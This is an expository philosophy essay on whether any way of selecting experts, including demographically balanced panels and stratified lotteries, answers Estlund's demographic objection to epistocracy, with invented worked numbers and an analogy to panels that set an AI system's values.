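# Can any way of choosing experts answer Estlund's demographic objection to epistocracy?

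## Why experts might be given power, and what Estlund's objection says

Epistocracy is rule by those who know more than others, or any arrangement that gives such people extra political power. The idea goes back at least to Plato, who wanted the wise to hold all political authority. David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, coined the word from the Greek *epistēmē*, knowledge, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), where he argued against the idea. He calls his main argument the demographic objection. A test that picks out knowledgeable people may also, without anyone intending it, pick out people who share some trait that damages their judgement, and the damage may cancel whatever their knowledge adds. Estlund thinks a reasonable suspicion of this, even without proof, is enough to defeat the group's claim to rule.

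Jason Brennan, the most prominent living advocate of epistocracy, lists several forms it could take, which Blunt (2020) repeats in *The Case for Epistocratic Republicanism*. A state might restrict voting to citizens who pass a test of political knowledge. It might seat experts in a chamber with a veto over the elected legislature, or give educated citizens extra votes. It might draw potential voters by lot and then examine them, or let everyone vote on the aims of government and leave the means to experts. Under any of these schemes, somebody must identify the people who know more and justify giving them power that others lack.

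### The three claims behind epistocracy

Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, breaks the case for epistocracy into three claims:

1. Truth: there are better and worse answers to political questions, and what makes them better or worse does not depend on the procedure people used to reach them.
2. Knowledge: some people, relatively few, know the standards for good answers better than others do.
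3. Authority: knowing better is a warrant for having political authority over those who know less.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2012) describes two usual democratic replies to the case for rule by experts: that political answers are a matter of personal preference, and that knowledge of the right answers is spread evenly among citizens. Estlund thinks both are weak. He assumes very little about truth. If gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust, and hardly anyone believes that nothing is unjust. A democrat who gives up all standards for outcomes must also explain why democracy is worth the trouble. The usual answer is that democracy is fair, but so is tossing a coin between two proposals, which gives everyone the same chance of changing the result, namely none, and costs far less than an election. Most people would still rather vote, presumably because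 they expect voters to do at least somewhat better than a coin.

The claim about knowledge is also modest. An epistocrat need not believe that anyone is infallible, or that all citizens would agree on who is wiser. Upbringing and schooling affect people's ability to judge right and wrong, and an epistocrat can say so and still believe that everyone deserves equal respect.

Estlund rejects the remaining claim, that knowing better gives experts authority over others. He calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority must come from something else, and expertise alone is not enough.

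Brennan tries to avoid this problem by reversing the claim about authority. On Blunt's account, he argues that the ignorance of some citizens justifies excluding them because their votes harm other people, not that the wise have earned power. It is doubtful that this helps him much. Excluding the ignorant protects others only if the remaining voters judge better than the whole electorate would have, and a critic can doubt that for the same reasons as before.

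### Mill's extra votes for the educated

Estlund tests his argument on the proposal he finds hardest to resist, which comes from John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Mill wanted nearly everyone to have a vote and some people to have several. He suggested that two or more votes might go to university graduates, members of the liberal professions, and anyone who had spent perhaps three years in a demanding occupation, such as foreman or banker. He rejected wealth as a ground for extra votes, except as a stopgap. He insisted on voluntary examinations open to all, so that even the poorest person could earn extra votes by showing the required ability. He also limited extra votes so that the people who held them, and the class they mostly came from, could never outweigh the rest of the community.

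Mill had two reasons for weighting votes. He feared that manual labourers, who would be the majority of voters, would legislate for their own class without having to persuade anyone else. He also thought that a country's institutions should express the conviction that some opinions are worth more than others. Estlund finds it hard to make sense of the second reason unless Mill also believed that weighted votes would produce better decisions.

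Mill's proposal to give everyone a vote, but extra weight to the votes of educated people, is a strong one partly because it avoids an objection that Aristotle raised to rule by a few. Aristotle saw that even if a few people are each wiser than anyone else, they would often decide better by including others. For example, several top performers on a college entrance test would do better working together than the best one would alone, although adding them lowers the average. Plato's small elite may therefore not be the wisest available group. Mill can accept this, because his proposal still counts every perspective. The value of wide discussion isn't an objection to his proposal either, because people can learn from a varied debate without everyone having an equal vote at the end.

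His scheme also favours the educated, whom an examination can identify, rather than "the wise", on whom people have no hope of agreeing. It starts from the premise, which very few people would want to deny, that education helps people to govern well.

Mill thought it impossible to establish which of two individuals is wiser, but possible to compare large bodies of people "with a certain approach to accuracy." In his view, a banker is likely to be more intelligent than a tradesman because the banker manages larger and more complicated interests. This reasoning relies on averages, and a group that is better on average in one respect can be worse on average in another. The examinations partly remedy this because they test each person directly, but they test only what an examiner thinks to ask.

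Estlund doubts that any form of epistocracy could succeed if Mill's moderate version fails. This is a doubt extrapolated from one case. A scheme that chose its experts by lot, for example, would differ from Mill's in who ends up with the power.

### When does an objection count?

Estlund's argument depends on the general acceptability condition, which holds that a justification for power must be open to no qualified objection. A qualified objection is one good enough to defeat the justification, even if it is mistaken. Estlund adapts the condition from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who held that political power must rest on principles that all reasonable citizens can accept. Estlund replaces "reasonable" with the blander "qualified" to avoid a dispute over what reason is. In *Democratic Authority* he applies the condition to legitimacy, by which he means the state's moral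 permission to enforce its commands with violence or prison.

Estlund says which objections are "qualified" only for the extreme cases. An objection does not count merely because somebody holds it. If a man rejects a constitution because it fails to make him king, or because it gives too much power to the fairies, nobody needs to answer him. But a false objection can still count. Suppose the pope really did have direct access to God's will. An atheist who doubted this would be wrong, but the doubt would be neither crazy nor vicious, and Estlund thinks the state still could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing him.

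Some critics think it elitist to disqualify anyone's point of view. But if every objection counted, a bigot who believed that black people were hostile aliens from another planet could defeat the case for universal suffrage. Other critics think that only true objections should count, because a false one should not be able to defeat a justification. Estlund replies that there is a true answer to whether mistaken views can defeat a justification, and that anyone who cares about truth should want to get that answer right too.

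Estlund gives no general test for the cases in between, and he acknowledges that he draws the line as he needs it. A critic can therefore accept the condition but deny that a particular suspicion deserves to count. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan instead concedes that epistocracy seems to fail the condition, but argues that universal suffrage is the greater injustice because citizens have a right that competent people exercise any power held over them. Anyone who agrees with him about the weight of that right can accept everything Estlund says about Mill and still support epistocracy.

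Mill himself could not have dismissed the condition so easily, because he wrote that differences in voting power must be ones that can be "understood and accepted by the general conscience and understanding". Estlund thinks this may show that Mill accepted something like the condition, but allows that Mill may only have worried, as a practical matter, that an arrangement people resent makes enemies.

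### The step that Estlund blocks

The political theorists Landa and Pevnick (2019) give the usual grounds for rejecting epistocracy, which are that reasonable people disagree about who is wiser and that the wiser group may be biased. The appeal to disagreement works well against popes and philosopher-kings but badly against Mill, because Estlund accepts that there is no qualified objection to what he calls the political value of education. This is the claim that, "other things equal", a well-educated population is likely to govern itself better. Readers may take "well-educated" to require literacy, some history and economics, a knowledge of how their government works, or whatever makes the claim most plausible.

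Mill needs more than the political value of education, which compares a population with more schooling to the same population with less. He needs the claim that where some people are well educated and others are not, giving the educated more votes would lead to better rule. That claim concerns two groups who already exist side by side, and the educated group may differ from the other in many ways besides schooling. The phrase "other things equal" protected the claim about a single population from this problem, but other things are seldom equal between actual groups.

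Estlund's example is racism. Suppose the people who sought education were on average more racist than others, and remained so after they had it. Each of them would have governed even worse without education, but their racism might cancel that advantage, so that the educated as a group governed no better than anyone else. Estlund does not claim that educated people are in fact more racist. His general objection is that educated people may disproportionately have damaging traits, which lower their chance of judging correctly, and that these may offset the admitted benefit of education. He thinks a common reaction to Mill already has this form, namely that university degrees go disproportionately to people of certain races and classes, and formerly to one gender, and that race, class and gender bias people even when they mean well.

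Estlund's objection applies even to experts who mean well, because an unrepresentative group of entirely public-spirited people can still go wrong through what it fails to notice. He treats the complaint that powerful people look after themselves as a special case. Selfishness distorts the result only when the group is unrepresentative. If the interests of the educated were a random sample of the population's, and the group were large enough, each member could vote selfishly and no particular interest would gain.

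Before settling on the demographic objection in *Democratic Authority*, Estlund tries another and gives it up. Its premise is that nobody has to surrender their moral judgement to experts, so a citizen may always reasonably deny that the results of expert rule are for the best. It seems to follow that a citizen may deny that the experts are wiser. But the same reasoning would allow a citizen to deny that good schooling for everyone improves government, and it would defeat any argument for democracy based on the quality of its decisions. Estlund also finds a gap in the reasoning. One can accept that an arrangement tends to do better and still judge that its effects so far have been bad, because a tendency may take longer to show. He wants an objection to rule by the educated minority that doesn't deny the value of education, and the demographic objection is one.

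The objection also requires very little of the person who raises it. She need not show that the educated have a damaging trait, and the trait may even be one that nobody can measure or name. Other citizens may reasonably think she is wrong. As long as her suspicion is not disqualified, the claim that the educated rule better is open to a qualified objection, and Mill cannot use that claim to justify giving them extra votes. A defender of Mill may ask why similar doubts do not defeat equal voting. Estlund replies that equal voting is the default, the arrangement that stands when nobody has justified a special claim to rule.

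### Unfair exclusion and worse decisions

Two complaints are called the demographic objection, and both apply to the literacy tests once used to keep black citizens from voting in the American South. One is that the tests were unfair to the people they excluded, however well the remaining voters judged. The other is that the tests made decisions worse by excluding the people who knew most directly about a leading injustice of the time. Estlund notes that many people objected on grounds of fairness, but he bases his own objection on the quality of the decisions and thinks it would hold even if the tests had been procedurally fair.

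Brennan's *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018) makes nearly the same distinction. In one version of the objection, unequal representation of social groups is unfair in itself. In the other, giving advantaged groups more power will help them and harm the disadvantaged. Brennan rejects the first because, he argues, a concern for fair procedure does not lead to universal equal suffrage anyway. He argues that some forms of epistocracy escape the second, and that against the rest it relies on questionable empirical assumptions. But Estlund's worry is wider than the harm Brennan describes, because a damaging trait could lead to decisions that are bad for everybody, including the advantaged.

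The reply about empirical assumptions is also weaker against the political scientists Sean Ingham and David Wiens. In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021), they argue that whatever leads some people to become competent may also lower their chance of choosing correctly, and that until someone can rule this out, there is no reason to expect the average voter in an epistocracy to choose better. They do not claim that competent voters choose worse than others. On their account, the epistocrat must provide the empirical evidence. Their argument also does not use the general acceptability condition, so an epistocrat who rejects that condition still has to answer them.

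If the unfairness lies in the unequal representation of social groups, balancing the experts by race, class and gender would mostly fix it, but no way of choosing experts could fix it if it lies in unequal power as such. It is much less obvious whether a selection rule can protect the quality of decisions. Estlund defends the complaint about worse decisions, and from here on "the demographic objection" means that complaint.

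### The people who set an AI system's values

A similar choice of experts arises in artificial intelligence. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing. After that training alone, it produces cruel or dishonest answers about as readily as helpful ones. Its developers then shape its conduct mainly in two ways. They write down rules or principles, sometimes in a long document called a constitution, and train the model to give answers that fit them. They also have people compare the model's answers, and adjust it to produce more of what those people prefer. Somebody therefore decides which requests the model should refuse, what it should say to a user who asks about abortion, and when it should put honesty before kindness. The people who make these decisions, the value-setters, are at present mostly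 developers' own staff and the people they hire or consult, and their decisions reach everyone who uses the system. The epistocrat's argument can also be made for choosing value-setters by what they know: some values are better than others, some people can tell which, so those people should decide. Estlund's doubt then applies to them too, although he framed his condition for states that send people to prison, which a company that trains a model does not do.

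Suppose a developer appoints a panel of twelve people to write the values of its next model, drawing them from everyone who has passed an examination in ethics, law and the workings of AI systems. The examination measures real competence, and studying for it makes any given person better at deciding what the model should do, all else being equal. Suppose also that the people with the time and inclination to pass it tend to share some other trait, perhaps an impatience with religious ways of life that they do not notice in themselves. When the panel decides how the model should answer a devout user, it might do worse than twelve people chosen at random from the public. A religious user could grant that the examination tests the right things, but suspect the panel of this impatience and reject its claim to decide for her.

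## How a qualified group can judge worse than the public

A religious user who agrees that the examination improves judgement, but doubts that the people who passed it judge better than the public, may seem to contradict herself. Ingham and Wiens explain why she doesn't. Epistocrats rarely spell out how they get from the value of knowledge to the value of rule by knowledgeable people, so Ingham and Wiens reconstruct the reasoning for them:

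1. Competence raises a person's chance of voting correctly.
2. So competent citizens are more likely to vote correctly than other citizens.
3. An electorate chosen for competence has a larger share of competent voters than an electorate of everybody.
4. So the average voter in the chosen electorate is more likely to vote correctly.

They define competence as any knowledge or ability that a workable test can detect and that raises a voter's chance of voting correctly. The epistocrat may choose both the test, such as an examination or a university degree, and the standard of correctness, such as justice or the common good. This makes the opening claim true by definition, but it does not follow that competent citizens vote correctly more often than others. Estlund rejects the same inference in Mill's argument, because education can make someone a better judge than they would otherwise have been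 without making them a better judge than other people.

Medicine has the same problem. Drugs called statins lower each patient's risk of heart disease. But doctors prescribe them to people who are already in danger, so the average patient on statins can still be more likely to develop heart disease than the average person who doesn't take them. This shows that a real cause need not produce the correlation one would expect.

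An epistocrat might define competence as whatever makes people more likely to vote correctly. Competent voters would then do better by definition, but nobody would know who they are. Blind loyalty to one party would also qualify as competence whenever that party was the better choice. Ingham and Wiens therefore insist on comparing universal suffrage with a test that somebody could actually run. They accept that some people who would fail the test today would study if their vote depended on it, and they count these people as competent.

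### What else comes with competence

Ingham and Wiens draw the problem as a diagram with four points. F is some fact about a person's background or character, C is competence, V is the person's vote, and A is any other attribute. One path runs from F to C to V, because F helps the person become competent and competence improves the vote. Another path runs from F to A to V, because F also gives the person an attribute that affects the vote separately from competence. C and A therefore tend to occur in the same people, although neither causes the other, and selecting voters for C also selects for A. Statisticians call F a confounder. The attribute may raise or lower the chance of a correct vote, and the damaging traits in Estlund's objection are those that lower it.

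One source of such bias is unequal opportunity to learn. Surveys of basic political knowledge regularly find that white people score higher than black people, rich people than poor people, employed people than unemployed people, and men than women. Brennan himself reports these gaps in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), a post on the blog 200 Proof Liberals that he adapted from his paper. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* attributes the lower scores of black citizens to unequal access to schools and workplaces where people pick up political knowledge. Race, income and parents' schooling also influence how people vote in ways unrelated to knowledge, for example by shaping whom they mix with and which sources they trust.

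Critics of epistocracy usually assume that this second influence is a prejudice, but Ingham and Wiens show that it need not be. They imagine a country where members of the dominant race are more likely to go to university and so to pass a test in economics. Party A is the better choice at the next election, and Party B has a history of encouraging racial division. Some graduates might be racially prejudiced and vote for B. Even if none of them is, members of the minority may still avoid B because of its history, or favour A because they work in unionised workplaces and A has old ties to the labour movement. In either case, the people who fail the test vote correctly more often than those who pass because they happen to lean towards the right answer, even though those who pass have no moral or intellectual fault.

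An epistocrat could object that this is luck, and that the same lean would favour the wrong party at another election. Ingham and Wiens reply that competent voters also do better by luck, because their advantage depends on who gets to learn, what else those people have in common, and which choices come up. That reply works for any single election but is weaker over many, because a lean that helps at some elections and hurts at others should roughly cancel out, while competence, by assumption, keeps helping. A trait that damages judgement whatever the right answer is poses a much greater threat to the epistocrat.

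Differences in motivation are a more likely source of traits like that, and they would remain even if everyone had the same schooling. Almost anyone in an established democracy can find out what the candidates stand for, but few people bother. A single vote almost never changes the result, so we need another explanation for those who do. Ingham and Wiens suggest that some of them enjoy collecting facts that confirm what they already believe, or want ammunition for arguments. Apathetic citizens have no such reason to learn, though they might be more willing to change their minds if they did. A test of knowledge about the parties would then fill the electorate with committed partisans. If partisans take in information selectively, they may be worse than apathetic voters at recognising the better option, whichever party offers it.

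Hannon (2022), citing several earlier studies, notes that the people who know most about politics also tend to be extremely partisan. This establishes a link between competence and partisanship, but not how often partisanship leads people to vote wrongly. If the effect is small, knowledgeable voters would still do better than the rest. Ingham and Wiens also mention conscientiousness, which researchers have linked to better grades and test scores and, in some political settings, to conservative views. Whether that would hurt or help depends on whether the conservative option is the right one.

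Both sources could affect the AI developer's panel. People with children, two jobs or no university nearby have less time to prepare for the examination. The examination also attracts people who want to decide what the model does, and those who want this badly enough to study for it may have already made up their minds. Even if the developer paid for everyone's study leave, the panel could still include too many of these people.

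### The worked panel in numbers

How much a trait damages a group's judgment depends on how common it is and how much it lowers the accuracy of each person who has it. The numbers below are invented and give the chance that a person picks the better of two possible rules for the model.

Someone with no special training and no damaging trait picks the better rule with probability 0.60. Training of the kind that the examination measures adds 0.10. The trait, an unnoticed impatience with religious ways of life, subtracts 0.30, and it subtracts the same amount from trained and untrained people. One person in ten qualifies. In the public as a whole 20% of people have the trait, but in the qualified pool, everyone who passes the examination, 60% have it. A town of 1,000 people would then divide like this:

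| | Number of people | Chance of picking the better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, without the trait | 40 | 0.70 |
| Trained, with the trait | 60 | 0.40 |
| Untrained, without the trait | 760 | 0.60 |
| Untrained, with the trait | 140 | 0.30 |

Training raises everybody's chance, from 0.60 to 0.70 among people without the trait and from 0.30 to 0.40 among people with it. Yet the 100 qualified people average 0.52, while the whole town averages 0.55. If the developer draws twelve panel members at random from the pool, about seven will have the trait, compared with two or three if it draws them from the town.

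The general rule is that the chosen group does worse than the public when

(gap in trait share × loss from the trait) > (gap in competence × gain from competence).

Each gap is the share in the chosen group minus the share in the public. The gap in trait share is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, which multiplied by the loss of 0.30 gives 0.12. Everyone in the pool is trained but only a tenth of the public is, so the gap in competence is 0.90, which multiplied by the gain of 0.10 gives 0.09. The pool falls short by 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03, the difference between 0.55 and 0.52.

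If nothing else changes, the pool and the public do equally well when 50% of the pool has the trait. At 40% the pool would average 0.58 and the epistocrat would be right. With the original trait shares, the pool would also catch up if training added a little over 0.13 instead of 0.10, or if the trait subtracted 0.225 instead of 0.30. A person can trust or suspect the panel without believing anything extreme. Two people who disagree about it could both value the examination equally and accept that some of its graduates are biased, and differ only over whether the share is nearer 40% or 60%.

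The rule treats the effect of training as the same for everyone. Epistocrats need not assume this, since Ingham and Wiens let them claim only that competence helps on average, and it may do nothing for some people, such as those of ill will. Estlund is more pessimistic about such people, remarking that knowledge might only make a bad person more dangerous. Suppose training does nothing for people with the trait, so the 60 trained people who have it stay at 0.30. The pool's average then drops from 0.52 to 0.46, while the town's drops only from 0.55 to about 0.54.

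Nobody could fill in the table for real politics. To measure how often people who pass an examination choose correctly, a researcher would have to know which choices were correct, and citizens disagree about that for the same reasons that they vote differently. Epistocrats usually avoid taking sides on which policies are best. This is sensible, but it means they can't check their own claim directly. The numbers are useful because they make clear which facts the dispute depends on.

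### Shared errors and majority votes

The comparison so far concerns individual members, but a panel decides as a group, and groups can do better than their members. The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that if all voters are equally likely to be right, with a better than even chance, and their errors are independent, then a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. Even the qualified pool, with its average of 0.52, is right more often than not. If its members' errors were independent, a majority of 101 of them would choose the better rule about 66% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 90% of the time. An epistocrat could say that a panel's slight bias matters little if the panel is large.

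That depends on independence, which means that one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. A secret ballot doesn't guarantee independence, because voters who never influence each other can still be influenced by the same thing, such as the evidence they saw, the concepts they learned or the overheated room they sat in (Dietrich and Spiekermann, *Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). *Jury Theorems* gives the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer caught on camera. Almost every juror will get that case wrong, and a bigger jury is more likely to convict him.

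A trait that many panel members share works like the camera footage. Suppose the impatience with religion lowers a member's chance of being right by 0.50 on three in every five questions the panel decides, and makes no difference on the rest. The average loss is still 0.30, so the members' overall averages are the same as before. But the pool averages 0.70 on the questions the trait doesn't affect and only 0.40 on those it does. Without discussion, a large panel drawn from the pool would get nearly all of the unaffected questions right and nearly all of the affected ones wrong, so it would be right about 40% of the time. One member chosen at random would be right 52% of the time. The large panel does worse because, as members are added, a majority becomes less likely to reach the right answer by chance on the affected questions.

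The effect is modest for a group as small as the worked panel. Eleven members (an odd number, to avoid ties) would reach the right answer about 55% of the time with independent errors and about 52% with these shared ones. A very large vote of the whole public would do far better. Its members' average chance of being right is 0.61 on the untouched questions and 0.51 on the others, which is just enough for ten thousand voters to get about 98% of even the harder questions right. This last figure is too high, because it holds only if ordinary voters share no source of error except this trait, and they surely share others.

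Jury theorists' results include this limit. Condorcet assumed that voters are always better than a coin toss. Dietrich and Spiekermann assume only that they tend to be, meaning that a voter's chance of being right is at least as likely to be a given margin above one half as the same margin below it. Larger groups are then still more reliable, but they do not become infallible. Their reliability approaches the chance that the shared circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the chance that they point neither way. The panel does not satisfy even this weaker assumption, because its members have a 0.40 chance of being right on three-fifths of the questions and never a 0.60 chance, so adding members doesn't help.

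Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that anybody who knows he is wrong more often than right can improve by reversing his answers. A trained member who has the trait is right only 20% of the time on the questions it touches, so reversing his answers there would make him right 80% of the time. But he would have to know which questions those are and that he usually gets them wrong, and he has no reason to look for a bias he hasn't noticed. Discussion might help if another member saw the problem. It helps less when most members think alike, since people who share their information and habits of reasoning have little to teach each other. The panel's composition therefore matters even to an epistocrat who plans to let it deliberate for months.

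### Why engineers can still choose the bridge

Ingham and Wiens accept that selecting for competence is not always suspect, since it would be absurd to object to leaving the approval of medicines to medical scientists. They limit the argument to cases that meet two conditions. Competence must be spread unevenly enough through the population that it goes along with other attributes, and those attributes must plausibly affect people's decisions in a way that offsets the benefit of competence.

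They apply the conditions to a choice between two designs for a bridge. Engineering knowledge is not spread at random, and in most countries engineers differ from the public in gender and class. But there is no reason to think that gender or class affects which design a trained engineer will prefer, so the diagram has no arrow from A to V and nothing offsets the benefit of the training. Some attributes that go with engineering, such as conscientiousness, might even improve the choice. When an attribute could make the choice worse, it is usually a financial interest in one of the designs, and the authorities can ask about that and exclude the people who have it.

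The case is this clear only because the question is so narrow. If the council also asked its engineers which neighbourhood should take the traffic, their answers could depend on whether they live near the proposed route and whether they drive or take the bus, even though their training is the same. The engineers' judgment is therefore protected by the kind of question they answer, and a single committee, such as the value-setters' panel, can face questions of both kinds. Whether a set of instructions would let a user make a poison is close to a technical question, but how the model should speak to someone who believes that her illness is a divine test is not, and impatience with religion could easily affect the answer.

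The condition that competence be unevenly spread can also fail, and the epistocrat could then answer the objection. If a government drew a large random sample of citizens and trained them all, the trained people would resemble everyone else except in their training. Ingham and Wiens discuss lotteries of this sort and also ask whether statistical methods could simulate a better-informed electorate. But the usual way of finding experts is to look for people who are already competent, and they did not become so at random.

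### Worse, no better, or open to doubt

Some writers draw much stronger conclusions from the demographic objection than others do, and an epistocrat's reply can answer one of these conclusions without answering the others.

In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, Brennan reads the demographic objection as a prediction that epistocracy will harm disadvantaged groups. On this reading, the objector is claiming that the share of the trait in the pool is above the break-even point, and ought to have evidence for this. Brennan replies that an advantaged electorate would most likely do such harm by voting selfishly, and that on average people don't vote selfishly. Even if he is right, his reply does not cover the partisan who sincerely believes he is serving the country, or the panel member who sincerely finds religious rules silly.

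Ingham and Wiens conclude only that there is no reason to expect the average voter in an epistocracy to choose better. They think this is enough, because nobody wants to give power to competent people for its own sake. If the only argument for epistocracy is that it would improve choices, and nobody has grounds to expect that, the argument fails. They also accept that the same reasoning gives no support to universal suffrage, and some critics have used it to argue against democracy.

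"No reason" is a strong phrase, however. Suppose a citizen has no idea whether the qualified pool has more or less of the trait than the public, and thinks the two equally likely, by equal amounts. Then the gap she expects in the trait is zero on average. Training still adds its 0.09, so she should expect the pool to average 0.64 and the public 0.55. In general, a known benefit of training is a reason to prefer the trained person, even if we know nothing about their other attributes. Ingham and Wiens could answer that she has no right to treat the two possibilities as equally likely, since nobody knows how all these attributes are related. A more convincing answer is that some attributes give specific cause for worry. Knowledgeable people tend to be partisan, for example, which is evidence of a difference in one particular direction. Their conclusion is therefore stronger where there is a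 plausible account of why the people who became competent would also judge badly than where the only worry is that they might differ from others in some way.

Estlund claims less about the experts than either, since his general acceptability condition means he needs only a reasonable doubt that the educated rule better. Ingham and Wiens say that he understates the argument, partly because he uses it to support the claim that educated voters are likely to do worse than others. But in 2003 he wrote only that educated people might be "no better able to rule wisely than others". He compares the person who suspects hidden bias among the educated to somebody who suspected that they leaned liberal or conservative before there was any way to check. That person might have been wrong, but she wasn't crazy, and the history of governments that gave some citizens more power than others gives her decent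 grounds for suspicion.

Estlund's objection requires little of the doubter, but its conclusion matters only to people who accept his condition. A developer who thinks it owes users only good decisions can grant that the religious user's doubt is reasonable and appoint the panel anyway. It would find it harder to ignore evidence that 60% of the qualified pool had the bias she suspects. A developer who does accept the condition may not be able to answer her doubt with evidence of its own. If it found that only 40% of the pool had the bias, the panel would be ahead of the public by 0.03, but she could still reasonably doubt the measurement or suspect some other bias that the developer never thought to measure.

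## Choosing a demographically balanced group of experts

The developer could try to answer the religious user by changing who sits on the panel. If most of the people who pass the examination come from a few groups, the developer can select from those who pass so that the panel has the same mix of groups as the public. Estlund raises this reply to his own objection and admits that it removes the doubts people usually voice about Mill's graduates. He thinks it still fails, because a doubter can point to another trait that the panel wasn't balanced for.

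### Estlund's exchange with a doubter

Suppose a critic's only objection to extra votes for the educated is that too many of them are white, rich or male. A government could remove this objection by giving the extra votes to only some of the educated, chosen so that each race, class and gender makes up the same share of them as of the population. This requires enough educated people in every group, and Estlund supposes that there are.

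Estlund next imagines a doubter who objects that nobody has balanced the group for religion. The government can check whether some religions are over-represented and, if they are, pick again. It can do the same when she asks about sexual orientation. These objections fail because officials can count how many experts have the traits she names.

Her next suspicion is that the balanced group still contains disproportionately many racists or sexists. Officials can't realistically count these, because few people will admit on a form that they are racist, and some who are don't know it. Estlund calls such traits "empirically latent". He grants that many untestable beliefs, such as those about ghosts and conspiracies, are simply crazy, but he doesn't include a suspicion of hidden racism among them. He suggests that there may often be no adequate grounds for disqualifying such a suspicion.

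Finally, the doubter says that the balanced group may well share some damaging trait that goes along with education and that nobody has thought of. Estlund calls such traits conjectural. To show that this is possible, he supposes that highly educated people are, without anyone knowing it, more sexually frustrated than others, and that they come to loathe their sexuality and govern as irrational puritans. Researchers could now check whether educated people rule more puritanically, but this doesn't help the epistocrat, because the doubter is worried about traits nobody has mentioned yet.

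Estlund then applies the argument to a voting scheme. A government takes everyone who can read, draws a sample from them that matches the population by race, class and gender, and gives each person in the sample two votes. Everyone else gets one, including the literate people left out to balance the sample. Literacy is surely useful to a voter, and the government has removed every bias it knows about. Estlund still finds the scheme objectionable, because the sample may contain other important distortions that we are unaware of, and someone who worries about this isn't being unreasonable. If this is why the scheme is objectionable, he sees no reason why the same worry should not defeat any other educational test.

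The example may not support Estlund as much as he thinks. Two people may read equally well, yet only one gets a second vote because too many people of the other's class can read. Many people would object to that, or to the insult to those who never learned to read, without thinking about hidden traits. Estlund's official claim needs only that the worry about unknown distortions is reasonable, but our discomfort with the scheme is poor evidence of that because there are so many other reasons to dislike it.

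The epistocrat also has the harder task, because the objection stands if even one suspicion survives. Estlund's case is weakest in assuming that a suspicion should count even when no one names the trait behind it. A suspicion about a latent trait, such as the panel's impatience with religion, is much harder to dismiss.

### What quotas do to the worked panel

Suppose men are half of the public but 90% of the qualified pool. A random draw of twelve from the pool would usually produce about eleven men and one woman. The developer instead draws six qualified men and six qualified women.

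The effect depends on how the impatience is spread between the men and the women who passed. Its share in the pool as a whole is 60%, as before, but many different combinations add up to 60%:

| Qualified men with the trait | Qualified women with the trait | Share on the balanced panel | Average chance of picking the better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 24% | 44% | 0.568 |
| 61% | 51% | 56% | 0.532 |
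| 58% | 78% | 68% | 0.496 |

The unbalanced pool averages 0.52 and the public 0.55. If 64% of the men who passed have the trait but only 24% of the women do, balancing lifts the panel above the public, and the epistocrat can answer the objection. If the figures are 61% and 51%, balancing helps a little but leaves the panel below the public. If the trait is more common among the women who passed than among the men, balancing makes the panel worse.

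Balancing cuts men's share of the seats from 90% to 50%, so the share of the panel with the trait falls by 0.40 times the difference between the men's rate and the women's. That share has to fall from 60% to 50% to match the public, so the trait must be at least 25 percentage points more common among the qualified men than among the qualified women. A selector who knows only who is a man and who is a woman sees the same ninety men and ten women in every row of the table, so he couldn't tell which row describes his pool even if he knew that 60% of it had the trait.

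He could make a guess if he knew why people who pass the examination tend to have the trait. Ingham and Wiens gave two sources of selection bias, unequal opportunity and motivation, and quotas work differently on them. If the trait comes from unequal opportunity, it tends to be more common in the groups that had the opportunity. For example, if the examination mostly selects people from secular, well-off homes, a quota by class or religion should bring in people without the trait. If the trait comes from motivation, quotas do much less, because a balanced panel will still be full of keen people of both sexes. Strong partisanship, which Hannon linked to political knowledge, is probably closer to the second case.

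Another difficulty is that the quota fills its seats with women who passed the examination, and they may differ from other women in the respect that matters. The same is true of a quota for religious believers. The believers who spend a year studying ethics, law and AI may well be those whose religion affects their lives least, or those most impatient with stricter forms of it. Someone who doubts the panel can see a believer on it and still doubt that he would understand her.

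Estlund's proviso about having enough people matters here too. The town of 1,000 has only ten qualified women, and the panel needs six of them, so a qualified woman has a 60% chance of serving and a qualified man has about a 7% chance. If two of the ten decline and the developer also wants some of the six to be religious, or poor, it may have no choice about which women to appoint.

### How balance affects traits that nobody balanced

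Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in the design of citizens' assemblies, which are made up of ordinary people chosen by lot to deliberate on a public question. Organisers often stratify the draw by dividing the population into groups, or strata, giving each stratum its fair number of seats, and drawing at random within it. *No Stratification Without Representation* (Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia, 2019) examines how stratification affects a group that the organiser doesn't know about, such as the people who will hold a certain opinion after hearing the evidence.

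They assume that everyone in the population has the same chance of a seat. Every group, named or not, then gets its proportionate share of the seats on average over many draws, and stratifying doesn't change that average. It changes how far a single panel is likely to stray from it. Let *p* be the share of the population with the hidden trait, *pᵢ* the share within stratum *i*, *wᵢ* the stratum's share of the population, and *k* the number of seats. If we ignore the fact that seats and people come in whole numbers, the variance in the number of seats that go to people with the trait is

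*k p*(1 − *p*) − *k* Σ *wᵢ* (*pᵢ* − *p*)².

The term before the minus sign is the variance of a simple random draw. The term after it measures how unevenly the trait is spread across the strata, and it is never negative. So in this idealised case stratifying never increases the variance, and the more unevenly the trait is spread, the more stratifying reduces it.

In their example, a panel has twenty members, and the population is 1,000 people, half of them women. Some opinion is held by 500 people. If 90% of the women and 10% of the men hold it, stratifying by gender reduces the standard deviation of the number of panelists who hold it from about 2.2 to about 1.3. If half of each sex holds it, stratifying makes almost no difference.

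Seats come in whole numbers, which complicates this slightly. Women's fair share of the 99 seats in the Irish Citizens' Assembly was about 50.66, so a fair procedure has to give them 50 seats on some draws and 51 on others, and careless rounding across many strata can add a lot of variance. Benadè and his co-authors designed a rounding method that keeps the variance for any hidden group to at most (*n* − 1)/(*n* − *k*) times that of a simple random draw, where *n* is the population and *k* is the number of seats. For the Irish assembly this factor is about 1.00003.

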